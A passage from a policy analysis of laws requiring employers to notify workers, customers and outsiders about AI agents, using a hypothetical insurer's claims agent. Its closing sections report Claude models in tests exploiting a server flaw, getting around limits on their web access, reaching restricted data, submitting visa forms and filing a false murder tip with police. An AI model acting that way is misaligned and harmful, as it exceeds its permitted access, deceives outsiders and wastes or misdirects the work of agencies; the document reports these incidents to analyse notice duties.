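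State notice laws apply even to employees who have no union. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, requires nearly every employer with staff in the state to notify employees if it uses AI for recruitment, hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, discharge or the "terms, privileges, or conditions of employment". It also prohibits them from using AI in ways that discriminate. The amendment leaves the timing and content of the notice to the state's Department of Human Rights. The department's early draft rules would have required employers to name the product and its supplier, describe the decisions and data involved, and give a contact.

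An employee who receives no notice can file a complaint under the Human Rights Act, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the state starting a case. For the insurer, the broad reference to conditions of employment matters most. The agent arguably affects those conditions if it chooses which handler gets the difficult claims, but if it only pays small claims, the insurer is using it to make decisions about customers, even though the handlers' jobs also change.

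California finalised two sets of AI regulations in 2025, as Ogletree Deakins notes. The set from the state's privacy agency requires a "pre-use notice" for automated decision-making technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, a human in making a significant decision. In employment, significant decisions include hiring, promotion, pay, dismissal and the allocation of work. Employers that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and those that start later must give notice before they use it.

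The notice must explain in plain language:

- the specific purpose of the technology;
- what kinds of personal information affect its output;
- what it produces and how the business uses the result; and
- the person's rights to opt out and to obtain information about how the business used the technology on them.

"Allocation of work" covers more than the EU AI Act's list, which includes only allocation based on behaviour or personal characteristics. An agent that sends each claim to the next free handler uses personal information (who is free) without a manager making the choice, so on a literal reading the insurer would owe a notice even for an ordinary queue. The insurer could avoid this by having a team leader decide, but that person would have to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result, so a quick daily approval would not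 be enough.

The handlers would probably learn about the routing but be unable to opt out of it. An employer need not offer an opt-out from technology used to allocate work if the technology serves that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules also exempt businesses below the size thresholds in California's privacy law, mainly annual revenue of roughly $27 million, so the 15-person brokerage would probably be exempt. Employers that are covered can leave trade secrets out of the notice.

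### Colorado's repeal and California's bills of 2026

Colorado's original AI Act would have been the broadest state law on high-risk AI, but it did not take effect as planned. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

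The new Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. In employment, these decisions include those about access to a job, selection for it and pay, according to Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. Employers will have to give notice before use, follow a process after an adverse decision and keep records. Ogletree Deakins notes that the Act protects employees as well as applicants, whom Colorado's privacy law leaves out. Only the attorney general will enforce the Act, and Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026) says that important details depend on rules not yet issued. The Act would not cover the claims agent unless the agent's routing affected something like a handler's bonus.

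In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill on automated management that would have required employers using AI in employment decisions to give employees and applicants written notice. HR Dive reported that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover "even the most innocuous tools". The objection has some force, because workers who often receive notices about scheduling software may well ignore one about an agent that is taking over their job.

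On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed several narrower bills. Unions had campaigned for nine bills and won seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Two of the new laws directly concern notice.

SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), summarising a CNBC report, reports that if an employer relies "primarily" on AI, a person must check the decision against other information, such as personnel files. The employer must then give the employee written notice of the AI's role, a description of the data it used and the name of someone who can explain. This could help a handler whom the insurer dismissed because of the agent's productivity scores, but it does not give the other 59 advance notice that the agent keeps such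 scores.

SB 951 expands what employers must disclose in California's existing 60-day notice of mass layoffs. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the employer must identify the job functions it will automate, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries of these notices. An employer that fails to give proper notice risks a civil penalty of up to $500 a day.

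This is the only one of the five American laws aimed at people losing work to machines, but its threshold is high. The existing mass-layoff rule applies at sites with at least 75 employees when 50 or more lose their jobs within 30 days. The insurer would have to send a notice explaining the dismissals if it dismissed all its handlers at once, but not if it dismissed 20 of them or let 60 leave over two years without replacing them.

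Earlier versions of SB 951 better matched how employers can use agents. The March draft, as California Senate (2026) summarised it, would have required 90 days' notice and barred employers from discharging the affected workers during that time. It would also have made employers tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. Legislators replaced the hiring notice with a state report on AI and hiring, due by 2028. An insurer that stops recruiting claims handlers therefore owes no notice under SB 951, although a hiring freeze may be the easiest way to shrink a department.

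For some public jobs, California has gone beyond requiring notice. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one law that prohibits replacing California State University faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be people. No comparable law protects claims handlers.

| Law | The agent pays small claims alone | The agent assigns claims by handlers' speed | A handler loses the job because of the agent's scores |
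|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Probably no notice | Probably notice | Notice |
| California privacy regulations | No notice to handlers | Notice, unless a person really decides | Notice, unless a person really decides |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No notice to handlers | Probably only if pay depends on it | Probably notice |
| California SB 947 | No notice | No notice | Notice after the decision if the employer relied primarily on AI |
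| California SB 951 | Only with a mass layoff | No notice | No notice for a single dismissal |

The laws provide least for the claims agent's most predictable effect, which the first column describes. New York City's law on automated hiring tools would not help either, because it covers only candidates for jobs and promotions. Like the EU AI Act, these laws mostly leave out employees whose work disappears.

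### Australia: consultation after a "definite decision"

Australian law deals with this problem more directly. Awards, which set binding minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, contain a consultation term that dates from a 1984 test case. Enterprise agreements, which are negotiated for a particular employer, must contain one too. Insurance shares an award with banking and finance, so either that award or an enterprise agreement would cover most of the insurer's handlers.

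The standard award term applies when an employer has made "a definite decision" to introduce major changes in production, program, organisation, structure or technology that are likely to have significant effects on employees. Significant effects include dismissals, a smaller workforce, different skills, fewer promotion opportunities, retraining and the restructuring of jobs. The employer must then

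1. notify the affected employees and any representatives they have;
2. give them the relevant information in writing, except confidential information whose disclosure would harm its interests;
3. discuss the change, its likely effects and ways to avoid or reduce the harm; and
4. promptly consider what they say.

The claims agent fits this trigger better than it fits any of the American ones, because the insurer is changing its technology and restructuring the handlers' jobs. The trigger applies whether or not the agent monitors anyone or decides anything about a named person. The term also has no minimum number of employees, so the 15-person brokerage would have to talk to its staff if the effects on them were significant.

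A weakness of the Australian duty to consult is that it starts only after the employer has decided on a change. The employer must then consult as soon as practicable, but an insurer automating small claims may already have chosen a supplier and announced the savings. A French insurer must consult before its board commits itself. Australian tribunals do expect staff to have a genuine opportunity to influence what happens next, so an employer that treats the discussion as a formality can still be in breach, but staff have to persuade the employer to change a decision it has already made.

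The wording also makes pilots attractive to employers. An insurer can run the agent for three months and say that it has decided nothing yet. A union might answer, as a French CSE could, that the pilot is itself a major change. That would be a reasonable argument, but the phrase "definite decision" gives the employer a stronger defence than the French text does.

An employer that breaches an award or agreement can face a civil penalty. Under the Fair Work Act, a redundancy is also not "genuine" if the employer did not follow the award or agreement's consultation term, so the employee can claim unfair dismissal. Compensation is often small, because the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, may conclude that proper consultation would have delayed the dismissal by only a few weeks.

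### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In late July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs in a customer service team because of a new AI voice bot that answered incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union said calls were in fact rising, and its members reported that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, and on 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said its initial assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business factors and that the 45 roles were not redundant. The employees could stay in their jobs, look for another position at the bank or leave.

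The commission did not have to rule, so the case is not a precedent on consultation or on AI. The bank's reversal also concerned staffing, not its use of the bot. Still, this is a rare case in which employees could check an employer's claim about automation within weeks, because they were answering the calls and knew how long the queues were.

The insurer's handlers would be in a similar position if management announced that the agent had halved their workload. They would know whether the remaining claims took twice as long, but they could not see how well the agent handled the claims that never reached them. To judge that, they would need the insurer's figures on complaints, reopened claims and wrong payments.

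The union probably mattered as much as the consultation term. An individual employee can ask for information under an award, but would find it much harder to collect evidence from a whole team and bring a dispute while the redundancies went ahead. The bank also had its reputation to consider, and a smaller insurer might have attracted less attention.

### New South Wales: allocation of work as a safety risk

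Australia's work health and safety laws can require consultation earlier than the awards do, before the employer has made a definite decision. In most of the country, an employer must consult workers when it proposes a change that may affect their health or safety. It must share information, give them a reasonable opportunity to comment and take their views into account.

In February 2026, the New South Wales Parliament passed an amendment extending the state's safety law to "digital work systems", a term that includes algorithms, AI, automation and online platforms. A business must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system creates excessive workloads, uses unreasonable performance measures, monitors people excessively or discriminates.

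The duty could apply to the agent's gradual rerouting of claims without anyone having to identify a decision about a named handler. Whatever the agent was built to do, a handler who constantly deals with bereaved customers may face a psychological hazard. Handlers may also face one if they all lose the simple claims that used to break up their day.

The amendment also lets union officials with a safety entry permit inspect a digital work system when they suspect a breach, subject to guidelines from the state regulator. In principle, an official could check how the agent distributes claims instead of relying on the employer's description. But if the agent works from a general instruction, the official may find little to inspect apart from its logs, and would need some technical skill to interpret them. A safety law also has limited use against job losses. If the agent took over all the small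 claims and left the remaining handlers with a comfortable workload, the employer would have met its duty on allocation.

### The United Kingdom: a right that employees must request

The Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004 brought the 2002 directive into UK law and remained in force after Brexit. They apply to undertakings with at least 50 employees, but an employer with no existing arrangement can normally wait until its staff ask for one. A valid request needs 2% of the employees (10% until April 2020), with a minimum of 15 people and a maximum of 2,500, so at the insurer it would take 15 of the 400. The employer must then negotiate an agreement on when it will inform and consult. If the talks fail, standard terms apply, and the employer must consult on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. This process can take longer than launching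 an agent, so handlers who first make a request when they hear about the agent will probably be too late. An employer that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to £75,000, but the Central Arbitration Committee, which hears complaints, cannot suspend the deployment. The Employment Rights Act 2025 left this procedure in place but strengthened the separate duty to consult before making 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days. Since April 2026, a tribunal can award each affected employee up to 180 days' pay, twice the previous maximum. Dismissing 20 handlers without consulting would probably cost the insurer far more than ignoring the 2004 regulations.

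## What workers and their representatives need to be told about an agent

Most of the laws described so far are more precise about when an employer must inform workers than about what it must tell them. The 2002 directive requires information that representatives can examine properly, while a bare announcement would probably satisfy the EU AI Act. Neither has a list of required information that suits an agent. A sensible way to draw one up is to consider what recipients can do with the information. At the insurer, one handler may lose the small claims to the agent, approve its proposals on the large ones and depend on it for the day's work. The handler needs different information for each of these situations.

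### Four groups and what they can do with the information

**Workers whose tasks pass to the agent** need to know which tasks will go and when, how many working hours the employer expects to save, and how it plans to use them. They can then retrain, apply for another post or challenge the employer's forecast. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026), a model works agreement from a joint office of Ruhr University Bochum and the metalworkers' union, would also require employers to tell staff about changes that a system may make possible only later. If the insurer's managers already hope to raise the payment limit from €1,000 to €5,000, they would have to tell staff at the start.

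**Workers who supervise the agent or answer for its output** can accept a proposal, change it or warn someone that the agent is going wrong. The doctors whom Lee and colleagues interviewed made the final decision themselves and wanted to know when the software was likely to be unreliable, for example because a scan was poor or a case did not resemble the training data. At banks, the software approved or refused loans, but staff had to deal with the customer. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. The bankers wanted to know which factors had led to a refusal and what the applicant could change.

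A handler will be in the same position as the bankers when a customer who claimed €800 for a carpet phones to ask why the agent paid €500. The insurer can't explain individual payments in advance, but its notice can state where handlers will find the agent's reasons for each one. Supervisors also need to know how much time they will have for checking and whether they are liable for mistakes. Ranft and Wannöffel's draft requires the employer to provide the time and exempts employees from liability unless they demonstrably acted with intent.

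**Workers to whom the agent assigns work, or whose data it reads,** can correct the data, object to a criterion or ask for a fairer distribution. An explanation of one assignment seldom helps them. The restaurant worker suspected that the same colleague was always at the bar because of speed, but could not check. Lee and colleagues conclude that people in this position need to see the criteria, the data and the pattern over time. The insurer could show each handler every month how their mix of claims compares with the department's average.

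**Representatives** can negotiate, call in an expert or go to court, and they can notice effects that no single worker would see. They need everything the other groups need, plus the business case, the alternatives management rejected, the full test results and the relevant parts of the supplier's contract. Ranft and Wannöffel propose that, before buying any AI system, the employer document the affected groups, the likely changes and the risks. These documents would go to the works council and to a commission with two members from each side and the company's data protection officer. Solidaires advises French representatives to ask about jobs, workload, health and monitoring, and not to accept that an AI feature is a purely technical matter.

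The evidence for these needs is uneven. Lee and colleagues interviewed only people who still worked regularly with decision-support software, not necessarily with agents that act alone, so we can learn little from their interviews about what people want to know when a system takes their work away. In two larger studies that they summarise, researchers asked what workers want AI to do, not what employers should disclose. One covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. In the other, 54 knowledge workers often expected generative AI to do menial work under human review, and worried about losing skills.

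### The contents of an adequate notice

An adequate notice would cover nine items:

1. **Purpose and tasks.** The insurer should name the tasks and quote the goal it has given the agent. An agent with the goal of settling claims quickly will make different choices from one with the goal of settling them accurately, and "improving efficiency" could describe either.
2. **Permissions.** A list of the agent's data, accounts, tools and spending limits marks the outer edge of what it can do, however unpredictable it is within that edge. A limit per claim is not enough, because an agent that may pay €1,000 can do so thousands of times. Staff also need to know who may change the permissions.
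3. **Actions that need human approval.** Handlers cannot take responsibility for a check unless they know that it is theirs. The supplier's brochure may not settle this, since the buyer often chooses the approval settings.
4. **Other agents and suppliers.** Each agent that receives part of the work is another possible source of error and another place where handlers' data may end up. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that preventing further harm may require intervening on these other agents too.
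5. **Logs and their readers.** The same record can clear a handler of blame for a wrong payment or help a manager to rank handlers by speed. Staff need to know who may open the logs, for what purpose and how long the insurer keeps them.
6. **Tests and known failures.** Supervisors with little time need to know where to look, so error rates for each type of claim help them more than one overall rate. The insurer should also state what it has not tested.
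7. **Who can stop the agent, and how fast.** A handler may well notice a run of wrong payments before a manager does. Reporting it achieves little if the only person who can stop the agent is away until Monday.
8. **Effects on jobs, workload and skills.** Forecasts can be wrong, so the employer should give figures and assumptions that employees can check later. A plan not to replace people who leave belongs here even if the employer will dismiss nobody.
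9. **A responsible person.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive actor after a failure. The person needs the authority to change or stop the agent, or they can only pass complaints on.

The table shows how far current law requires each item from a European insurer whose agent pays small claims and hands out the rest.

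| Item | Required now? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and tasks | Mostly, to representatives | National consultation law; in Germany also § 81, for each employee |
| Permissions | No | Proposal |
| Human approval | Only for significant automated decisions about the handlers themselves | GDPR; otherwise a proposal |
| Other agents and suppliers | Only if they receive handlers' data | GDPR; otherwise a proposal |
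| Logs and their readers | Yes, if the logs identify handlers | GDPR, plus German and French rules on monitoring |
| Tests and known failures | No | Proposal |
| Who can stop the agent | No | Proposal |
| Effects on jobs, workload and skills | Yes, to representatives in firms above the size threshold | 2002 directive and national law |
| Responsible person | In part | GDPR requires contact details for the employer and any data protection officer; a named person for the agent is a proposal |

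"No" means that no law names the item, but representatives may still be able to obtain it. A German works council can use § 90 to demand the documents it needs, and an American union can request relevant information, but both have to know what to ask for. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to give employers accuracy figures, but it will not require employers to pass them on to workers. The claims agent as launched is not high-risk, so the requirement will not apply to it. The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed list, but it does not cover office staff.

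### What developers disclose

The insurer can only pass on what it knows, and developers publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, in public sources and through correspondence with the developers. It found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and 135 of those gaps were among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. For the 13 products that automate business workflows, which are closest to what the insurer would buy, 69 of the 104 entries on these topics were empty.

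Developers disclosed no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing was available for 23. Only four had a published safety assessment of the agent itself. An assessment of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions.

Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others acted autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If the insurer used such a platform, a handler who wanted to halt water-damage payments would have to halt everything, and might hesitate.

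Developers may have run tests despite these gaps, and they may give paying customers more information than they publish. The AI Agent Index (2025) also leaves out agents built for a single field, such as a product sold only for insurance claims. Its data end on 31 December 2025 and its website still presents that edition, so some developers may have published more since.

Staufer and colleagues note that when businesses configure their own agents on a platform, the supplier cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Even with a better contract, the insurer therefore needs both the supplier's test results for the product and its own results for this agent with these permissions. It could get its own results by running the agent on closed claims. It should ask for the supplier's results before signing, while it can still choose a competitor.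 Ranft and Wannöffel would also have the contract require the supplier to document every modification and update.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Once the agent is running, workers need records of what it does to find out whether the notice was accurate. Chan and colleagues use the word "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They discuss three ways to obtain it:

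- **Identifiers** mark an output as the work of an agent, or of one particular agent. The company that runs the agent for its users can attach an "agent card" with its goals, tools, permissions and the people behind it.
- **Real-time monitoring** flags problems as they occur, such as a payment above the limit. It does not require anyone to store a record of everything else.
- **Activity logs** record what went into the agent and what it did, so that people can investigate later.

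An agent card would contain much of what the insurer needs for its notice, so the insurer could update the notice whenever the card changed.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log in which every entry names the agent, the model, the time and the tool, and includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the data sent to the tool. The organisation signs each entry, which also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging the whole sequence of actions, including handovers between agents, and giving each running copy of an agent its own identity. With such a log, the insurer could tell whether the claims agent, the fraud-checking agent or a handler caused a wrong payment.

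Handlers would still have to trust their employer to some extent, because it holds the signing key and could in principle rewrite the log and sign it again. If the works council received the latest hash every month, it could later detect such a rewrite without seeing any customer's claim.

For everyday use, handlers need something simpler than a chain of hashes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for an action ledger, which lets users check what an agent has done without approving each step. At the insurer, the ledger could be a page for each claim listing the agent's steps and reasons, which would help the handler who takes the call about the €500 carpet.

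*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build AI agents to keep detailed records automatically, unlike human agents, but that AI agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The insurer still needs someone with time to read those records.

An agent that belongs to someone else is harder to trace. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that nobody can yet reliably trace harmful behaviour to the account that deployed the agent. Under its protocol, an authorised party plants chosen signals in material that the agent reads, and the company hosting the model searches its logs for them. The insurer can avoid this problem with its own agent by giving it a separate account. If the agent worked under a handler's login, the log would record the handler as the person who paid the claim.

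### A model notice for the insurer

The following notice, with invented figures, covers all nine items on about one page:

> This notice is for all claims staff. From 1 March, an AI agent will read every new claim, with the goal of settling claims correctly within two days. It will pay valid claims of up to €1,000 by itself and send the others to the next free handler with a proposed decision. Only a handler can refuse a claim or pay more than €1,000. The agent can open claim files, policies and customers' bank details, and it can pay up to €150,000 a day in total. It cannot open personnel files or see how fast you work. Only the head of claims can change these limits. A second agent, from another supplier, looks for signs of fraud and receives no data about staff. Neither agent can bring in further agents. We log each agent's steps and, for claims that you decide, your name, the time and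 any change to the proposal. Only internal audit can open entries with names, and only to trace wrong payments. We delete these entries after a year. In a test on 5,000 closed claims of up to €1,000, the agent paid the wrong amount in 2% of all cases and 9% of those involving water damage. Its proposals on larger claims were wrong in 6% of cases, usually because they were too low. We have not tested it during a major storm. Any handler can pause both agents from the claims screen, which stops payments within a minute. We will not discipline anyone for a pause in good faith. We expect the agent to take over 40% of claims and 20% of working hours, equal to 12 full-time posts, and we will publish the actual figures on 1 June. We will dismiss nobody because of the agent before the end of next year, but we will not replace the six handlers who are retiring. The daily target falls from 12 claims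 to 9, and training on complex claims starts in February. The person responsible is [Name], head of claims, [phone number].

Handlers could use these figures to check whether the new target is fair. If the agent takes over 40% of the claims but those claims accounted for only 20% of the hours, the remaining 60% accounted for 80% of the hours, so they take a third longer on average than claims did before. Unless the agent's proposals save time, the target has to fall from 12 to 9 to keep the workload the same. An insurer that measured only the number of claims could wrongly conclude that its handlers had slowed down.

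The error rate is also easier to judge as a number of payments. At the old target, 60 handlers settled 720 claims a day, of which the agent would take 288. If it gets 2% of those wrong, it will make about six wrong payments every working day. Representatives would probably also ask about staffing, since the six retirements account for only half of the 12 posts.

If the insurer used the agent to assign claims by handlers' speed, which would make it high-risk, the notice that the EU AI Act will require could probably be a single sentence:

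> From 1 March, you will be subject to the use of a high-risk AI system in the claims department.

A handler could not tell from this sentence that the agent measured their speed, what else it did, how often it was wrong or whom to call about it.

### Unpredictable behaviour, secrets and too much detail

The insurer cannot list everything the agent will do. Ranft and Wannöffel make the broader point that nobody can fully predict the results of AI systems. But the insurer can describe the agent's limits. If the insurer has removed the agent's access to data on how fast people work, it can state that the agent cannot see this data, and that will stay true whatever the agent learns. If the insurer has only instructed the agent to ignore the data, the limit depends on the agent following the instruction, and the insurer should not write "cannot" in the notice.

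Some effects on staff become clear only once the agent is in use. For these, Ranft and Wannöffel propose a pilot of up to three months, which the two sides can agree to extend once by up to three more. The pilot ends with a joint review, and by then the employer must give the works council up-to-date information on the expected effects, including any savings in labour. The promise in the model notice to publish actual figures on 1 June has the same purpose.

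Suppliers may object that some of this information is a trade secret, but most of the notice is not, since handlers can be told who can stop the agent without seeing its source code. Test results and contract terms are more sensitive, but the insurer can show them to representatives or their expert in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how detailed the records are and how many each reader can see. The works council might receive monthly totals, and its expert a sample of logs without names. If a handler disputed a decision, the handler and the council could see the full record of that case.

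Under confidential access, as in the Hollywood writers' meetings, representatives may learn of a problem that they cannot discuss with their members. A confidentiality agreement should therefore let them publish their conclusions, for instance that the agent makes too many mistakes on water damage claims, even if the exact figures stay secret. If the supplier refuses to give its error rates even to the insurer, the insurer should tell its staff that nobody at the company has seen them.

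Security is a better reason for withholding details. A dishonest handler who knew that the agent paid up to €1,000 and was weak on water damage could advise friends to claim €950 for a wet carpet. Logs also need protection because they may contain sensitive data, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes in its account of Google's approach. The insurer has good grounds to withhold passwords and the exact signs of fraud that the second agent looks for, but not the €1,000 limit, which handlers would work out within days because smaller claims would stop reaching them. It could disclose the error rate for water damage and require a person to approve those claims until the agent improves. The notice should state what kind of information it omits and why, and a representative or expert should be able to check the omitted information.

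Too much detail can also defeat the purpose of a notice, because people stop reading. Readers also vary in how much they need. Lee and colleagues found that experts wanted brief signals they could check quickly, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from, but the software gave everyone the same information. The insurer could give all staff the one-page notice, add a page for each group with its own concerns, and send the complete file to the representatives. Many employees would probably be content with this arrangement. Ranft and Wannöffel cite a representative survey of 2,002 employees in Germany, in which respondents trusted works councils more than any other group to make sure employers consider employees' interests when introducing AI.

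The 15-person brokerage has no works council to read the complete file, so its employees would depend on the single page and on being able to see the rest on request. A firm of that size is also unlikely to run 5,000 test cases, so its notice would be only as good as the information from its supplier. The supplier could at least write most of the file once for all its small customers, since many would use the agent with the same standard settings.

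## Notice to customers, outside organisations and regulators

The insurer's notice to its staff does not reach the customer who claimed €800 for a carpet and received €500. A works council represents employees, whose interests only partly match those of customers. Claims handlers may notice mistakes that cost customers money and want them corrected. But a works council could accept an agent that is harsher on customers in return for a promise of no dismissals, and policyholders would have no say. An agent can also affect organisations that have nothing to do with the employer, because it can send messages, fill in forms and change records on their systems. Customers and outside organisations have to rely on data protection law, a few articles of the EU AI Act and rules for AI developers.

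### A policyholder whose claim the agent refuses

In the model notice, only a handler can refuse a claim. Suppose the insurer drops that rule and the agent refuses the whole €800 by itself.

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(11) of the AI Act will require organisations that use a high-risk system from the Act's Annex III to inform people that the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The duty to notify workers in Article 26(7) applies from the same date. The only private insurance uses in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. An insurer will therefore have to tell a customer that AI helped to set the premium for a health policy, but Article 26(11) will not require it to disclose that AI refused a claim under that policy.

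Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's part in a decision. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it too covers only systems in Annex III. For these systems, the company must also explain the main elements of the decision if the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 50 has also applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers systems that are not high-risk. Suppliers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the time the interaction begins, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the policyholder reports the damage in a chat with the agent, the chat must make this clear. If they fill in a web form and receive a letter from "Your claims team", the agent has arguably not interacted with them. Even a customer who knows that the chat is automated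 may assume that a person decides the claim.

| Provision | What the customer can learn | In force | The refused carpet claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | That they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covered only if the agent communicates with the customer |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | That a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 | Not covered |
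| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but of little use before December 2027 | Not covered |
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | That the decision is automated, and the logic behind it | 25 May 2018 | Probably covered if no person really decides |

The GDPR is more useful here than the newer law. If the agent alone refuses a claim, the refusal probably has a legal effect, since it denies the customer money that the contract may entitle them to. An insurer could still argue that €800 is too little to count as significant. If Article 22 applies, the customer can demand that a person review the claim. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.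 A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims fully automatically if they grant the request. Refusals have a much narrower exception, for fixed medical fees. The insurer's original plan fits these rules well, but its treatment of the carpet does not. An agent that pays €500 on a claim for €800 has refused €300, and management might overlook this because its statistics show no claims as refused.

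If a policyholder's burst pipe damages a neighbour's ceiling and the neighbour claims against the policyholder's liability cover, the insurer can't defend an automated refusal as necessary for a contract with the neighbour, because there isn't one. It would need the neighbour's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision, so in practice a claims handler should decide.

None of these rules asks customers for their views before launch, with one weak exception: the insurer may have to seek them in its data protection impact assessment, "where appropriate". But an adequate notice after the decision would be short, and the insurer could add it to every letter in which the agent pays less than the customer asked for:

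> An AI system assessed your claim and reduced it by €300 because it treated the carpet as ten years old. If this is wrong, you can reply with proof of purchase or call [number], and a claims handler who has not seen the system's decision will review your claim.

The customer can act on that letter because the one fact it gives about the agent's reasoning is the carpet's age, which the customer can check better than the insurer can.

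It is harder to tell customers that the second agent has flagged their claim as possible fraud, because an early warning would help a dishonest claimant. But if the insurer never tells them, honest claimants may not find out why a payment took two months. The insurer could wait until it has finished investigating and then tell the customer that an automated check caused the delay, without saying exactly what looked suspicious. If it shares its suspicions with other insurers, it should tell the customer when it does so, because the customer may find it hard to buy cover elsewhere.

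### Claude on other people's websites

Policyholders know which company has their claim, but the organisations affected by Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 had no reason to expect any contact with the models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude did on real websites during tests and everyday work by staff. Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on its own web access. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites.

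In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police learned of the incident on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

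*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that another model submitted one visa application through the State Department's public form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department had processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found so far as minimal, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. Both judgements seem fair on the known facts. But the impact in Philadelphia was low largely because the website that received the tip marked it as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so it never reached a detective. A slightly more convincing witness statement might have taken up an investigator's time or drawn attention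 to an innocent person.

Most consultation duties apply when an organisation decides to put a system into use, and the incidents also fit this trigger poorly. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was running a test and had no intention of doing business with the police, so a works council with full access to its deployment plans would have found nothing about them. Outsiders are at risk as soon as an agent can act on their systems, whether the company calls its project research, a pilot or general use.

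### Advance notice or prompt notice

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic therefore could not have warned the Philadelphia police that Claude was about to visit their site. A general announcement that an AI model might visit any website in the coming months would not have given the police any information they could use.

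However, Anthropic could have used copies of websites for the test, or asked some owners for permission beforehand. According to ABC News, the instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. A technical block on submissions would have been safer than a longer list of instructions, because nobody would have had to think of every kind of form in advance. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), which protects website owners better than any notice could.

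Nobody could have given advance notice of the earlier cybersecurity incidents, because nobody at Anthropic knew about them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. All four cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

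Outsiders can only expect prompt notice after accidents like these. In the Philadelphia case, 81 days passed between the tip and Anthropic's call to the police, 72 of them before Anthropic discovered what had happened. The GDPR gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities once they are aware of it. Under the same deadline, Anthropic would have had to tell the police by 1 October, six days earlier than it did but still 75 days after the tip. A duty to check regularly what agents have sent to outsiders would have done more to speed up notice than a stricter deadline.

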